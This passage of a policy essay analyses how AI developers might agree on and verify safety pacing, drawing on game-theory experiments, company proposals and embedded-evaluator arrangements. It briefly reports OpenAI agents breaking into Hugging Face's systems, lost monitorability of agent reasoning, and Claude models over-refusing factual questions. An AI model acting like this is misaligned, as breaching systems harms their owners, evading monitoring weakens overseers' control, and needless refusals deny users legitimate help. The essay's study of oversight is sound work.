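The technology also changes while developers negotiate. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with every 196 days since 2019. At the faster rate, it would grow about seventeenfold in a year. METR later lowered some of the recent values, so the exact rate is uncertain.

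Fourteen months passed between the EU code of practice and the White House Accord. If the lead changed every seven weeks, Epoch's median, it could change eight times in that period. If negotiators agree to a test designed for this year's models, next year's may all pass it easily, or the test may miss their most dangerous abilities. The company that was ahead at the start of the talks may also be behind by the end and want different terms.

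More time would help negotiators only if the models stopped changing meanwhile. If the models keep changing, negotiators could agree on a procedure for updating the tests instead of trying to settle every test in advance. They could also start with a quick, modest measure, such as embedded evaluators.

Each company faces internal pressure to cut testing, even when companies are not negotiating with each other. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. OpenAI has long expressed concern in its charter about a race "without time for adequate safety precautions" (quoted in Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*).

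Tests of a finished model are especially likely to be cut short because they come last. Suppose a developer plans eight weeks of testing before a launch, and training then takes three weeks longer than expected. If the launch date is fixed, only five weeks remain, although nobody decided that the model needed less testing. If a rival then announces a similar product for the week before the launch, managers may cut another two weeks. A minimum testing period that starts when training ends would delay the launch instead of shortening the tests. Evaluators who work inside the company could also start before the model is finished, and they would notice if the company cut the testing period short.

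More time helps only if researchers can use it well. Amodei believes that slowing AI made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He now thinks that spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

### What hurried individuals can tell us

*Spontaneous giving and calculated greed* (Rand, Greene and Nowak, 2012) reported that individuals cooperated more when they had to hurry. In a game with four players, people who had to decide within ten seconds gave more to a common project than people who had to wait. The paper proposed that many people cooperate out of habit, and that time to think lets them calculate what they would gain by being selfish.

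A larger test did not reproduce the effect, so the time limit itself probably made no difference. Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017) combined 21 new experiments in a *Registered Replication Report* and found almost no difference between hurried and delayed players (−0.37 percentage points). A difference of about 10 points appeared only when they excluded players who had missed the time limits. But that excluded about two-thirds of the hurried players, and those who decided quickly may have been more generous to begin with.

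We can learn little about AI companies from either result. The players had seconds to decide what to do with a small sum, whereas a company's managers can spend weeks discussing a launch with lawyers, engineers and investors. The time limit also left the payoffs unchanged, so it could affect choices only by changing how the players thought. For a developer, every week of delay may give a rival customers or a technical lead, so managers could still decide to hurry after a month of calm thought.

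## Disagreement over the terms

Developers who want an agreement can still spend all their negotiating time arguing over its terms. In the earlier bargaining problem, A and B each got 3 from the testing standard that suited their own products, 2 from the other standard, and 0 if they agreed on neither.

Suppose they receive these payoffs every week until new AI models make both standards obsolete in 12 weeks. If A accepts standard Y today, it gets 2 a week for 12 weeks, or 24. If it holds out for four weeks and B then gives in, A gets 3 a week for the remaining eight, which is also 24. A will therefore hold out for up to four weeks to get 3 a week instead of 2. If the standards will be useful for three years, A will hold out for up to a year. In this example, the longest worthwhile delay is always a third of the standard's useful life.

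### Why a longer future can delay agreement

The political scientist James Fearon (1998) argued in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that states trying to cooperate usually face a coordination problem and then a prisoner's dilemma. They first have to bargain over which of several possible agreements to adopt. Once they have chosen, each may gain by cheating. Other researchers had tended to ask which of the two problems a given issue was. AI companies may likewise face a coordination problem before they sign a pledge and a prisoner's dilemma afterwards.

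Theorists of cooperation had seen a long future together as helpful, because a state that cheats today can lose many years of benefits. Fearon agreed that this makes an agreement easier to enforce, but argued that a long future can also make the same agreement harder to reach. The terms will last for all those years, so states have more reason to hold out for better ones.

He modelled the negotiation as a war of attrition, in which two states want different deals and the first to give in accepts the other's. His example is the United States and France each refusing to back down over a trade concession. Neither state knows when the other will give in, but each knows the odds. If both hold out, those odds make giving in now and waiting a little longer equally attractive.

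For each week they wait, A and B each lose the 2 they could have had by giving in. If both discount the future at a rate of *r* per week, getting the better standard is worth an extra 1/*r* in total. The gain and the loss balance if each developer gives in at a rate of 2*r* per week. The combined rate is then 4*r*, so the average wait is 1/(4*r*). At a discount rate of 1 per cent a week, that is 25 weeks. If the developers care more about the future and the rate is 0.5 per cent, it is 50 weeks.

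On average, each developer does only as well by holding out as it would have by giving in on the first day, and together they lose a fifth of what an immediate agreement would have brought them. This share is the same at either discount rate, but people outside the negotiations live with the danger for twice as long in the second case.

States in the model settle much sooner when the gap between the two deals is smaller. If the standards yielded payoffs of 2.6 and 2.4 instead of 3 and 2, the average wait at a 1 per cent discount rate would fall from 25 weeks to about four. States also settle sooner if the benefits of cooperating will last only a short time. AI companies might therefore agree faster on temporary rules, although they would have to bargain again at each renewal.

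Fearon's model also gives a reason to be wary of agreements that come easily. States that expect they can't enforce any deal have no reason to bargain seriously over it, and may sign one they don't intend to keep. The White House Accord has no deadlines or penalties, as the commentary newsletter AI Central points out, so its signatories had little to lose by accepting wording they disliked, and would have more reason to fight over a law.

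A state has more bargaining power when it would lose little if the talks failed. Such a state is also quicker to break an agreement that favours the other side, so sometimes only agreements that favour it can last. In a negotiation over AI safety, the company least worried about the danger would therefore have the strongest position.

The model does not prove that a long future will cause delay. In some of its outcomes, one state gives in immediately. It also includes only two possible deals, whereas real negotiators can often compromise between the two. Fearon acknowledges this, but notes that leaders may find new offers hard to make because they have to win over agencies and interest groups at home. Developers who expect a decisive breakthrough within a year also have less reason to hold out for better terms.

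### Who should pay more when some start out richer

Parties may also disagree because they start from unequal positions. Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, tested this with 240 students in Magdeburg. They used Milinski's collective-risk game and kept its target of €120 for six players who started with €40 each. Groups that missed the target faced a 50 per cent risk of loss.

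A computer made the contributions in the first three rounds. In equal groups, it took €2 a round from every player. In unequal groups, it took €4 a round from three players and nothing from the other three. When the players began to choose for themselves, every group had contributed €36, but the "rich" players in unequal groups had €40 left and the "poor" had only €28. In half the groups of each kind, players had two chances to make a nonbinding pledge of how much they would contribute.

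| | No pledges | Non-binding pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal groups that succeeded | 5 of 10 (50%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Unequal groups that succeeded | 2 of 10 (20%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |

In effect, the unequal groups had to bargain over the remaining €84. The table below shows three ways to divide it and what players could expect on average if nobody contributed any more.

| Each rich player pays | Each poor player pays | Rich player keeps | Poor player keeps |
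|---|---|---|---|
| €14 | €14 | €26 | €14 |
| €18 | €10 | €22 | €18 |
| €20 | €8 | €20 | €20 |
| Nothing | Nothing | €20 on average | €14 on average |

If everyone paid the same amount from then on, the poor players could expect to end up with no more than if they did nothing. The same would be true of the rich players if the payments left everyone with €20. Both groups would gain from an arrangement between these two, but the rich would prefer one closer to equal payments, and the poor would prefer one closer to leaving everyone with the same amount.

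Players' opinions about fairness varied with their wealth. When asked after the game whether the rich should contribute more in the later rounds, 90 per cent of poor players agreed, compared with 62 per cent of rich ones. In unequal groups that succeeded, rich and poor players contributed about €20 each over the whole game, so the rich had made up for their late start. In those that failed, the rich contributed an average of €12.83 and the poor €18.17. Rich players in successful groups had also given more in the first round in which they had a choice, €3.17 compared with €2.06 in failed groups. This may have encouraged the other players, though generous groups would have been more likely to succeed in any case.

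In Tavoni and colleagues' experiment, where everyone knew the exact target, players mostly kept their pledges. In Barrett and Dannenberg's later experiment, players who did not know the threshold promised a lot and contributed little. Pledges may help people divide a known burden, but help less when nobody knows how large it is. Tavoni and colleagues had only ten groups in each version, so even the rise from two successes to six could be chance (*p* = 0.085), and the fall from five to two is weaker evidence.

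A company that reaches the frontier late is partly in the position of the poor players, because the leaders built their early models and customer base before most safety rules existed, while the newcomer would have to meet the rules from the start. The newcomer could reasonably consider equal duties unfair, but the leaders could just as reasonably reply that the newcomer's models are as dangerous as their own.

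### The terms AI companies have proposed

The most detailed terms come from Anthropic. In November 2026, Amodei proposed that American legislation on frontier AI should rest on five principles, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes in full:

1. Developers would have to assess a model's risks when they start to train it and when they start to use it internally, as well as before release. They would also have to disclose serious incidents.
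2. A government agency, or outsiders it approves, would test and audit models. The authorities could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk.
3. Developers would admit embedded evaluators.
4. A much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before its developer could use it to improve the next one, and the agency could extend the wait.
5. Safety and security requirements would rise with a model's capability, and the authorities could stop training or deployment if a developer did not meet them.

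Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas. He also wants developers to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with the new law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports both proposals but adds that liability alone is not enough. Both proposals would raise costs for a large developer, which might have to comply with several states' laws and could still lose in court.

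An earlier Anthropic framework, from June, indicates who would have to comply. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that the framework covers developers that train a model with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic would review these thresholds at least once a year.

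In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind instead proposed a standards body led by the United States and modelled on FINRA, a private organisation that regulates American brokers under federal supervision. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* explains that developers would give the body their frontier models 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. Start-ups and universities whose models were not at the frontier would be exempt. Hassabis also wanted the body to be able to slow the industry if necessary, according to *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026).

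A rule that applies at release affects companies differently from one that applies during training. A developer could avoid a release test by keeping its best model private, and still use the model to speed up its own research. Amodei's first and fourth principles would cover that model.

OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but by late September they reportedly planned to found a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by themselves (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, citing people familiar with the plan, says they hoped to launch it by early 2027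 without government oversight. Leaving the government out means one fewer party has to agree on the terms, but the companies lose the party that could make others comply.

OpenAI has asked for consistent federal rules but argues that companies should not wait for them. In NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Backs Federal AI Safety Framework As Capabilities Race Ahead*, Altman says OpenAI now writes a safety case, an explicit argument that the work is safe enough, before major training runs that use reinforcement learning. He wants other developers to create their own standards and work with OpenAI on the best version.

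On 30 November, the day Amodei published his five principles, OpenAI proposed two of its own, which the Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) summarises. The first is a limit on how intelligent AI may become relative to people, which could rise as safety methods improve. The second is that developers should show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The main question at the first threshold would be whether people can still monitor the model.

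OpenAI thinks perplexity, used alongside other evaluations, is the most promising measure for these thresholds. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so a lower score is better. The choice of measure could favour some companies. Later training can make a model much better at solving problems without making it better at predicting text, so a developer that relied heavily on such training could gain capability without approaching a limit based on perplexity alone.

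### What Meta and xAI refused

The heads of Meta and xAI signed the White House Accord, and Elon Musk endorsed pacing, but their companies' responses to the EU code of practice are clearer evidence of which terms they would reject. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. In July 2025, Meta refused to sign any of it. Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, calling other parts harmful to innovation and the copyright provisions an overreach.

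The AI Act still applied to both companies, so each had to show in some other way that it met the obligations covered by the chapters it had rejected. xAI's choice shows that a company can accept safety terms and still object to others in the same package. The EU let companies sign each chapter separately, and it might have lost xAI's commitment on safety if it had insisted on all three.

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have a further reason to object to some terms. An agency can order a developer to withdraw a model that runs only on the developer's own servers, but nobody can recall the copies of an open-weight model, so the agency would have to set strict requirements before release. A developer that gives its model away also has less revenue to pay for tests.

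The table below shows who would bear the cost of each position and who would benefit. The entries are inferences from the terms, since none of the companies has published a full estimate of the costs.

| Position | Who would pay most | Whose position it would protect |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's five principles | The largest developers, including Anthropic | Developers that already have evaluators and large safety teams |
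| Hassabis's standards body | Any developer, American or foreign, with a frontier model to sell in the United States | Developers already used to government testing, and exempt start-ups |
| Standards Authority without government oversight | Its members | Its three founders, which would shape the first standards |
| OpenAI's capability limits | Developers that reach a threshold before their safeguards are ready | Cautious developers that would otherwise fall behind |
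| Meta's refusal and xAI's partial signature | People who wanted the protections in the rejected chapters | Meta's and xAI's freedom to choose how they comply |
| Light rules for open-weight models | The public, if a released model proves dangerous | Smaller developers and the businesses that use their models |

In Amodei's case, the effect of a waiting period would depend largely on which models lawmakers applied it to. Anthropic's 14-day trial covers models that advance the state of the art. If a law did the same, the leader would have to wait while companies behind it used their latest models freely and caught up. If the law covered every model above a fixed level, the companies would keep roughly their current order. Two developers could therefore both support a waiting period but disagree about which models it should cover.

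### The charge that leaders want to shut out rivals

The newsletter AI Central accuses the leading AI companies of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it and uses them for its own benefit. It argues that the Accord's signatories already take every measure the Accord calls for, and that the text suggests turning those measures into law over time. The signatories would then have written a law they already comply with, while open-weight developers and mid-sized competitors would have to build the same teams and procedures from nothing. The newsletter adds that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, has publicly called the companies' safety campaign a moat, or a barrier to keep competitors out.

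Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI developer Cohere, says in the Los Angeles Times article *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that the rules can't come from "a small group of commercially aligned companies" protected by an antitrust waiver. Gomez competes with those companies, so he too has an interest in the terms.

The leading companies answer this mainly through the exemptions they propose. Anthropic's June framework would exempt any developer below its thresholds, and Hassabis would exempt start-ups and universities. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) argued that companies and open-source projects should be able to build less capable models without licences or audits, and its *AI progress and recommendations* says most developers and open-source models should face minimal additional burdens. OpenAI also argues that shared standards are needed to protect cautious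 developers. It says it paused work on its most capable models in September despite the real competitive disadvantage, and that it often makes such decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards.

These exemptions are a good answer for a small start-up, but a weaker one for a company about to catch up with the leaders. If complying with the rules cost every developer $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 per cent of it, while one that had just passed Anthropic's threshold of $500 million would spend 10 per cent. Leaders have most reason to fear competitors like the second company. Charging developers for tests in proportion to their revenue, or phasing in the duties, would reduce this difference without exempting a dangerous model.

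But a rule can favour large companies and still be justified. Aircraft certification is easier for an established manufacturer to afford, but few people would exempt a new manufacturer's planes for that reason. Some of Amodei's terms are also hard to explain as a plan to protect Anthropic. He would let the government block Anthropic's training, let states impose stricter rules, and leave the company open to lawsuits. He could sincerely want those terms and still expect them to hurt smaller rivals more.

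The Accord is weak evidence of capture, since a voluntary document places no burden on companies that haven't signed it. A better test would be a law that weakened the leaders relative to their rivals, such as a waiting period only for the most advanced model. If the leading company still supported the law, that would count against the charge.

Other critics think the proposed terms are too weak. Mowshowitz calls even the practices Anthropic offers as a model "woefully inadequate". Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Amodei rejects a ban, and his proposals leave companies free to keep building more capable AI. The companies could therefore all agree on terms that these lawmakers would still reject.

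## Doubt about whether the others will keep their word

After developers agree on terms, each still has to decide whether to carry them out, and that depends on what it expects the others to do. In the earlier stag hunt, a developer would drop a pledge it would have preferred to keep if it was less than two-thirds sure that its rival would keep its own.

### How doubt grows with the number of parties

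If a single dropout ruins the pledge, a developer needs to be two-thirds confident that *all* its rivals will keep it. When *n* rivals are equally reliable and decide independently, the confidence it needs in each is the *n*th root of two-thirds.

| Number of rivals | Confidence needed in each | Chance that all keep the pledge if each is 90% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 90% |
| 2 | 82% | 81% |
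| 3 | 87% | 73% |
| 5 | 92% | 59% |
| 15 | 97% | 21% |

Five partners are not enough even if each keeps nine promises in ten, a record most people would call trustworthy. The last row has sixteen parties, the number of companies that initially signed the Seoul commitments.

The 92 per cent figure rests on the strong assumption that the five rivals decide independently. If a single event, such as a new law or a change of mood among investors, would decide what all five do, they are likely to keep or drop the pledge together, and the confidence needed in each falls towards 67 per cent. If the pledge could instead survive one dropout among the five, and the payoffs were otherwise the same, the figure would fall from 92 to about 77 per cent. But each developer might then hope to be the one dropout the others tolerate.

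### Groups that all wanted the same outcome

*Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (by the economists John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil, 1990) tested whether doubt alone can stop a group from coordinating. The experiment had seven sessions with 14 to 16 students each. In every round, each player privately picked a whole number from 1 to 7. A player earned $0.60, plus $0.20 times the lowest number anyone in the group picked, minus $0.10 times the player's own number.

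| Player's own number | Lowest in the group is 7 | Lowest is 4 | Lowest is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | $1.30 | $0.70 | $0.10 |
| 4 | – | $1.00 | $0.40 |
| 1 | – | – | $0.70 |

Every player earned the most when all of them picked 7, so they had nothing to bargain over, and nobody could gain by picking a lower number if the others picked 7. The only risk in picking 7 was that someone else might pick a lower number.

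In the first round, 33 of the 107 players picked 7 and only two picked 1. But the lowest number in a group determined everyone's earnings, and it was 4 or less in every group. The experimenters announced the lowest number after each round. Players who had picked higher numbers saw that they had wasted money, and went lower the next time. By the tenth round, 77 players picked 1, and the lowest number was 1 in every group.

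In some sessions the experimenters then removed the $0.10 charge, so picking a high number cost nothing, and nearly everyone picked 7. When the charge came back, the groups fell to 1 again. Seeing others cooperate when it was free had given players little confidence that they would cooperate when it cost money. AI companies that have all published safety policies may have similarly little confidence in one another when they ask each other to accept a delay.

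Pairs who stayed together for several rounds did much better. Of 14 pairs, 12 settled on 7, although the same people had just watched their large groups fail. Group size helps to explain the difference. If only 1 and 7 were available, picking 7 would be worthwhile for a player who was at least 50 per cent sure that everyone else would pick it. That requires 50 per cent confidence in one person in a pair, but about 95 per cent confidence in each of the 14 others in a group of 15. A player in a fixed pair can also pick 7 for a round or two to show the partner what to expect, whereas players in a large group cannot see one person's high number.

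Large groups can coordinate well if they start small. *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (Roberto Weber, 2006) describes groups that began as pairs and slowly added players, who could see the group's results so far. Some of these groups still coordinated well at 12 members, while groups that started with 12 fell to the lowest level of coordination. This supports letting two or three developers begin, if acting before the others would not harm them too much.

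### Why promises help more than they should

Van Huyck's players could not talk, but in *Communication in Coordination Games* (1992), Russell Cooper, Douglas DeJong and colleagues let people send messages before playing a two-player stag hunt. Without messages, players almost never reached the better outcome. They reached it about half the time when one player could announce a plan, and about nine times in ten when both could. Andreas Blume and Andreas Ortmann (2007) later found that messages also helped groups of nine in a game like Van Huyck's.

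The game theorist Robert Aumann had argued that developer B should learn nothing from developer A's promise to keep its pledge. In the earlier stag hunt, if A drops its pledge, it gets 3 if B keeps its own and 2 if B doesn't. So A wants B to keep the pledge whatever A intends to do, and it will make the same promise either way. Gary Charness (2000) tested this argument in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* and found that people mostly told the truth and believed each other, provided that they sent the message before they chose.

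People may dislike breaking their word, or may take a promise as a sign that the other person understands the game. A company's promise is a weaker signal. The chief executive who makes it may leave, the board may reverse it, and investors who never promised anything may press for a release. The laboratory results give good reason to let developers talk, but Aumann's objection gets stronger as the sums at stake grow.

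### What a public statement can change

A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. In *Rational Ritual* (2001), the political scientist Michael Chwe argues that public ceremonies and mass broadcasts help people coordinate by creating common knowledge. A viewer of a very popular television programme learns what an advertisement says and that millions of others have just seen it. Chwe found that makers of products that people want more when others buy them too, such as computers at the time, paid more per viewer to advertise on popular programmes.

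Suppose developers A and B each want to slow down if the other will. A is 90 per cent sure that B feels this way. But A thinks there is only a 50 per cent chance that B knows A's view, and expects B to keep racing if it does not. A therefore puts the chance that B will slow down at 45 per cent (0.9 × 0.5), well below two-thirds. If both declare their views on the same stage, A can be almost certain that B has heard, and A's estimate rises to about 90 per cent. This happens even though neither company has changed its opinion of the danger and A has learned nothing new about what B wants.

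Private messages are a poor substitute. If A writes to B, A doesn't know whether B has read the letter. If B replies, B doesn't know whether the reply arrived, and each further confirmation leaves its sender with the same doubt. Ariel Rubinstein's *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989) shows that rational players can still fail to coordinate after any number of such confirmations. Real executives would probably stop worrying after two or three, but they would still have trouble exchanging confirmations with five rivals at once.

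John Schulman hoped *Pacing the Frontier* would create common knowledge, which could therefore matter even if the statement persuaded nobody. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety at OpenAI, guessed that the signatories made up 8 to 10 per cent of all employees at frontier developers. But the statement made only the employees' views common knowledge, not their employers' intentions.

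If everyone sees one developer break a shared pledge, each of the others will expect the rest to lose confidence in the pledge, and may drop it for that reason alone.

### What a rival would have to observe

Promises can be common knowledge even when no one can see whether they are being kept, so each developer also needs to verify what the others do. Some promises are harder to verify than others.

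| Promise | What a rival would need to observe | How a developer could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Test for eight weeks before release | When training ended, which tests ran and what managers did with the results | Keep training during the tests, or ignore bad results |
| Wait 60 days before using a new model for AI research | Which models the staff use every day | Use a slightly different version under another name |
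| Slow down training | How many chips the company controls and what they are running | Rent chips elsewhere, or split a large run into smaller ones |

A release date is public, but almost everything else in the table happens inside the company. Outsiders therefore have the least evidence about the models that a developer uses to build the next generation and does not sell, and these models matter most for pacing.

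To prove it has slowed down, a developer has to reveal how fast it was going and why. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information on computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. A rival that received such records to check whether a developer had kept its promise could also use them to copy the developer's methods.

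An intermediary can reduce this conflict by examining the records and publishing only conclusions. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step in verifying any commitment to pacing, and compares them to the supervisors that bank regulators sometimes place alongside a bank's employees. Evaluators must keep the secrets they learn. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by codenames.

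METR's work at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 shows that an insider can learn a great deal that may not reach a rival. Its staff reviewed internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed researchers. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. An outsider relying on public information would have had trouble challenging Anthropic on that point.

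But readers could not check most of the reasoning about the speed of development. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would be commercially harmful and would show others how to go faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about.

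His argument is reasonable, and it shows a limit of verification by intermediaries. A rival now has to decide whether to trust METR instead of whether to trust Anthropic. Even with full access, the answer may be unclear, since METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### The negotiations over what evaluators may publish

An evaluator can only build confidence between rivals if it is free to publish what it finds, including bad news. When Amodei promised embedded evaluators in September 2026, he said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". In October, Reuters cited two people familiar with the talks who said that Anthropic and OpenAI had been seeking significant control over publication, and that as recently as 5 October they wanted strict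 editorial control.

The companies feared that evaluators might carry trade secrets to competitors. The negotiators discussed having employees watch the evaluators, and barring an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The second measure would make leaks less likely but would prevent the same people from comparing two rivals, and developers in a stag hunt need that comparison most.

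Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic replied that the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, criteria, conclusions and choice of what to publish, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. It said that its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

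By 8 October the talks with Anthropic had progressed, and a week later the company announced terms with METR. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. METR is in the top tier, which adds employee-like access.

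OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and conversations with employees. The terms for three of the evaluators show how much the phrase "embedded evaluator" can cover:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
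|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and duration | Six people; ongoing | Six people for four months | An approved team for six weeks |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and staff | A handful of models, selected tests and records |
| Important limits | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Information from conversations with staff needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof | No published results on models used only inside OpenAI |
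| Redactions | Narrowly defined; METR can challenge them publicly | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Non-public information; Transluce can disclose whether this affected its conclusions |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. The restriction on internal models is a serious problem for pacing, because a rival could not learn from Transluce's public report whether OpenAI was using an unreleased model to speed up its research. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can act on them but is part of the organisation under review.

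Critics compared OpenAI's programme with Sam Altman's September promise of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the terms fell short of Altman's promise.

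Apollo Research did obtain the right to explain publicly under what conditions it worked and what it could not examine, which makes some of these limits less damaging. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls this right "meta-transparency". If OpenAI declines to confirm something that an employee told Apollo, Apollo can report the refusal. A rival may then learn that information is missing, even if it cannot learn what the information is.

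These rights matter because evaluators depend on the companies they examine. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, none of which had a right to approve it. But METR let any company withdraw silently before approving the use of its private information. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR's openness about these compromises makes it more believable, but Google still can't use a report that avoids comparisons to check whether Meta is keeping its commitments.

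The evaluator also has to know what to ask for. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating. Reuters reported that the work took six days over three visits, and that the researchers received more complete records only on the last visit, after they had noticed gaps. Researchers without the expertise to notice those gaps might have published a confident report based on incomplete data.

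### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employees can tell an evaluator which records are missing, but only if they feel safe doing so. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him orally he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, but didn't say what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job", he added. He believed he was really dismissed for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

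Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and denied that he had ever shared the company's intellectual property. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the three dismissed employees warned in a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership that their dismissals were having a chilling effect on former colleagues.

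OpenAI denied that it had punished anyone for raising concerns. In a statement in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI's research leaders said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. They said OpenAI remained committed to embedded assessors and agreed with the letter that being able to monitor models is important.

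Outsiders can't settle this dispute, because OpenAI has not published the evidence and the employees say they never saw it. OpenAI named METR among its assessors in November, so the fear that it would use the dismissals to break with METR has not come true so far. The effect of the dismissals on other employees doesn't depend on who was right. An engineer at OpenAI knows that three people who worked on safety, at least one of whom dealt with METR as part of his job, lost their jobs over the handling of information. Unless the engineer can tell what was and wasn't allowed, the safest choice is to say little to evaluators. Under Apollo's terms, an employee who is not on the approved list can't have a substantive conversation with Apollo unless OpenAI is told.

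Clear rules about what staff may tell evaluators would protect both sides. Companies have a legitimate interest in preventing leaks, and evaluators need to know that a permitted conversation won't end anyone's career. In October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, and more than 200 researchers signed a public letter calling for protection from retaliation.

### A test that two rivals ran on each other

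In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic also ran their own safety tests on each other's models, and they published the results in August. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and o3, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Felstead cites the exercise as an example of safety testing between competitors.

Anthropic reported that OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well as Anthropic's own models in most of its tests, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude models often refused to answer factual questions when they were unsure, in up to 70 per cent of cases, which avoided errors but made them less useful. Both companies agreed to let a competitor publish such findings, and neither ended the exercise because of them.

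The exercise was a small success because it required little of either company. The models were already available to customers, so testing them revealed few secrets, and neither company had to delay anything. Only two companies took part, which is also the group size at which Van Huyck's players did best. The result gives some reason to expect that rivals could exchange evidence about finished models, but letting a competitor inspect a training run would be much riskier.

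### How nuclear plants inspected one another

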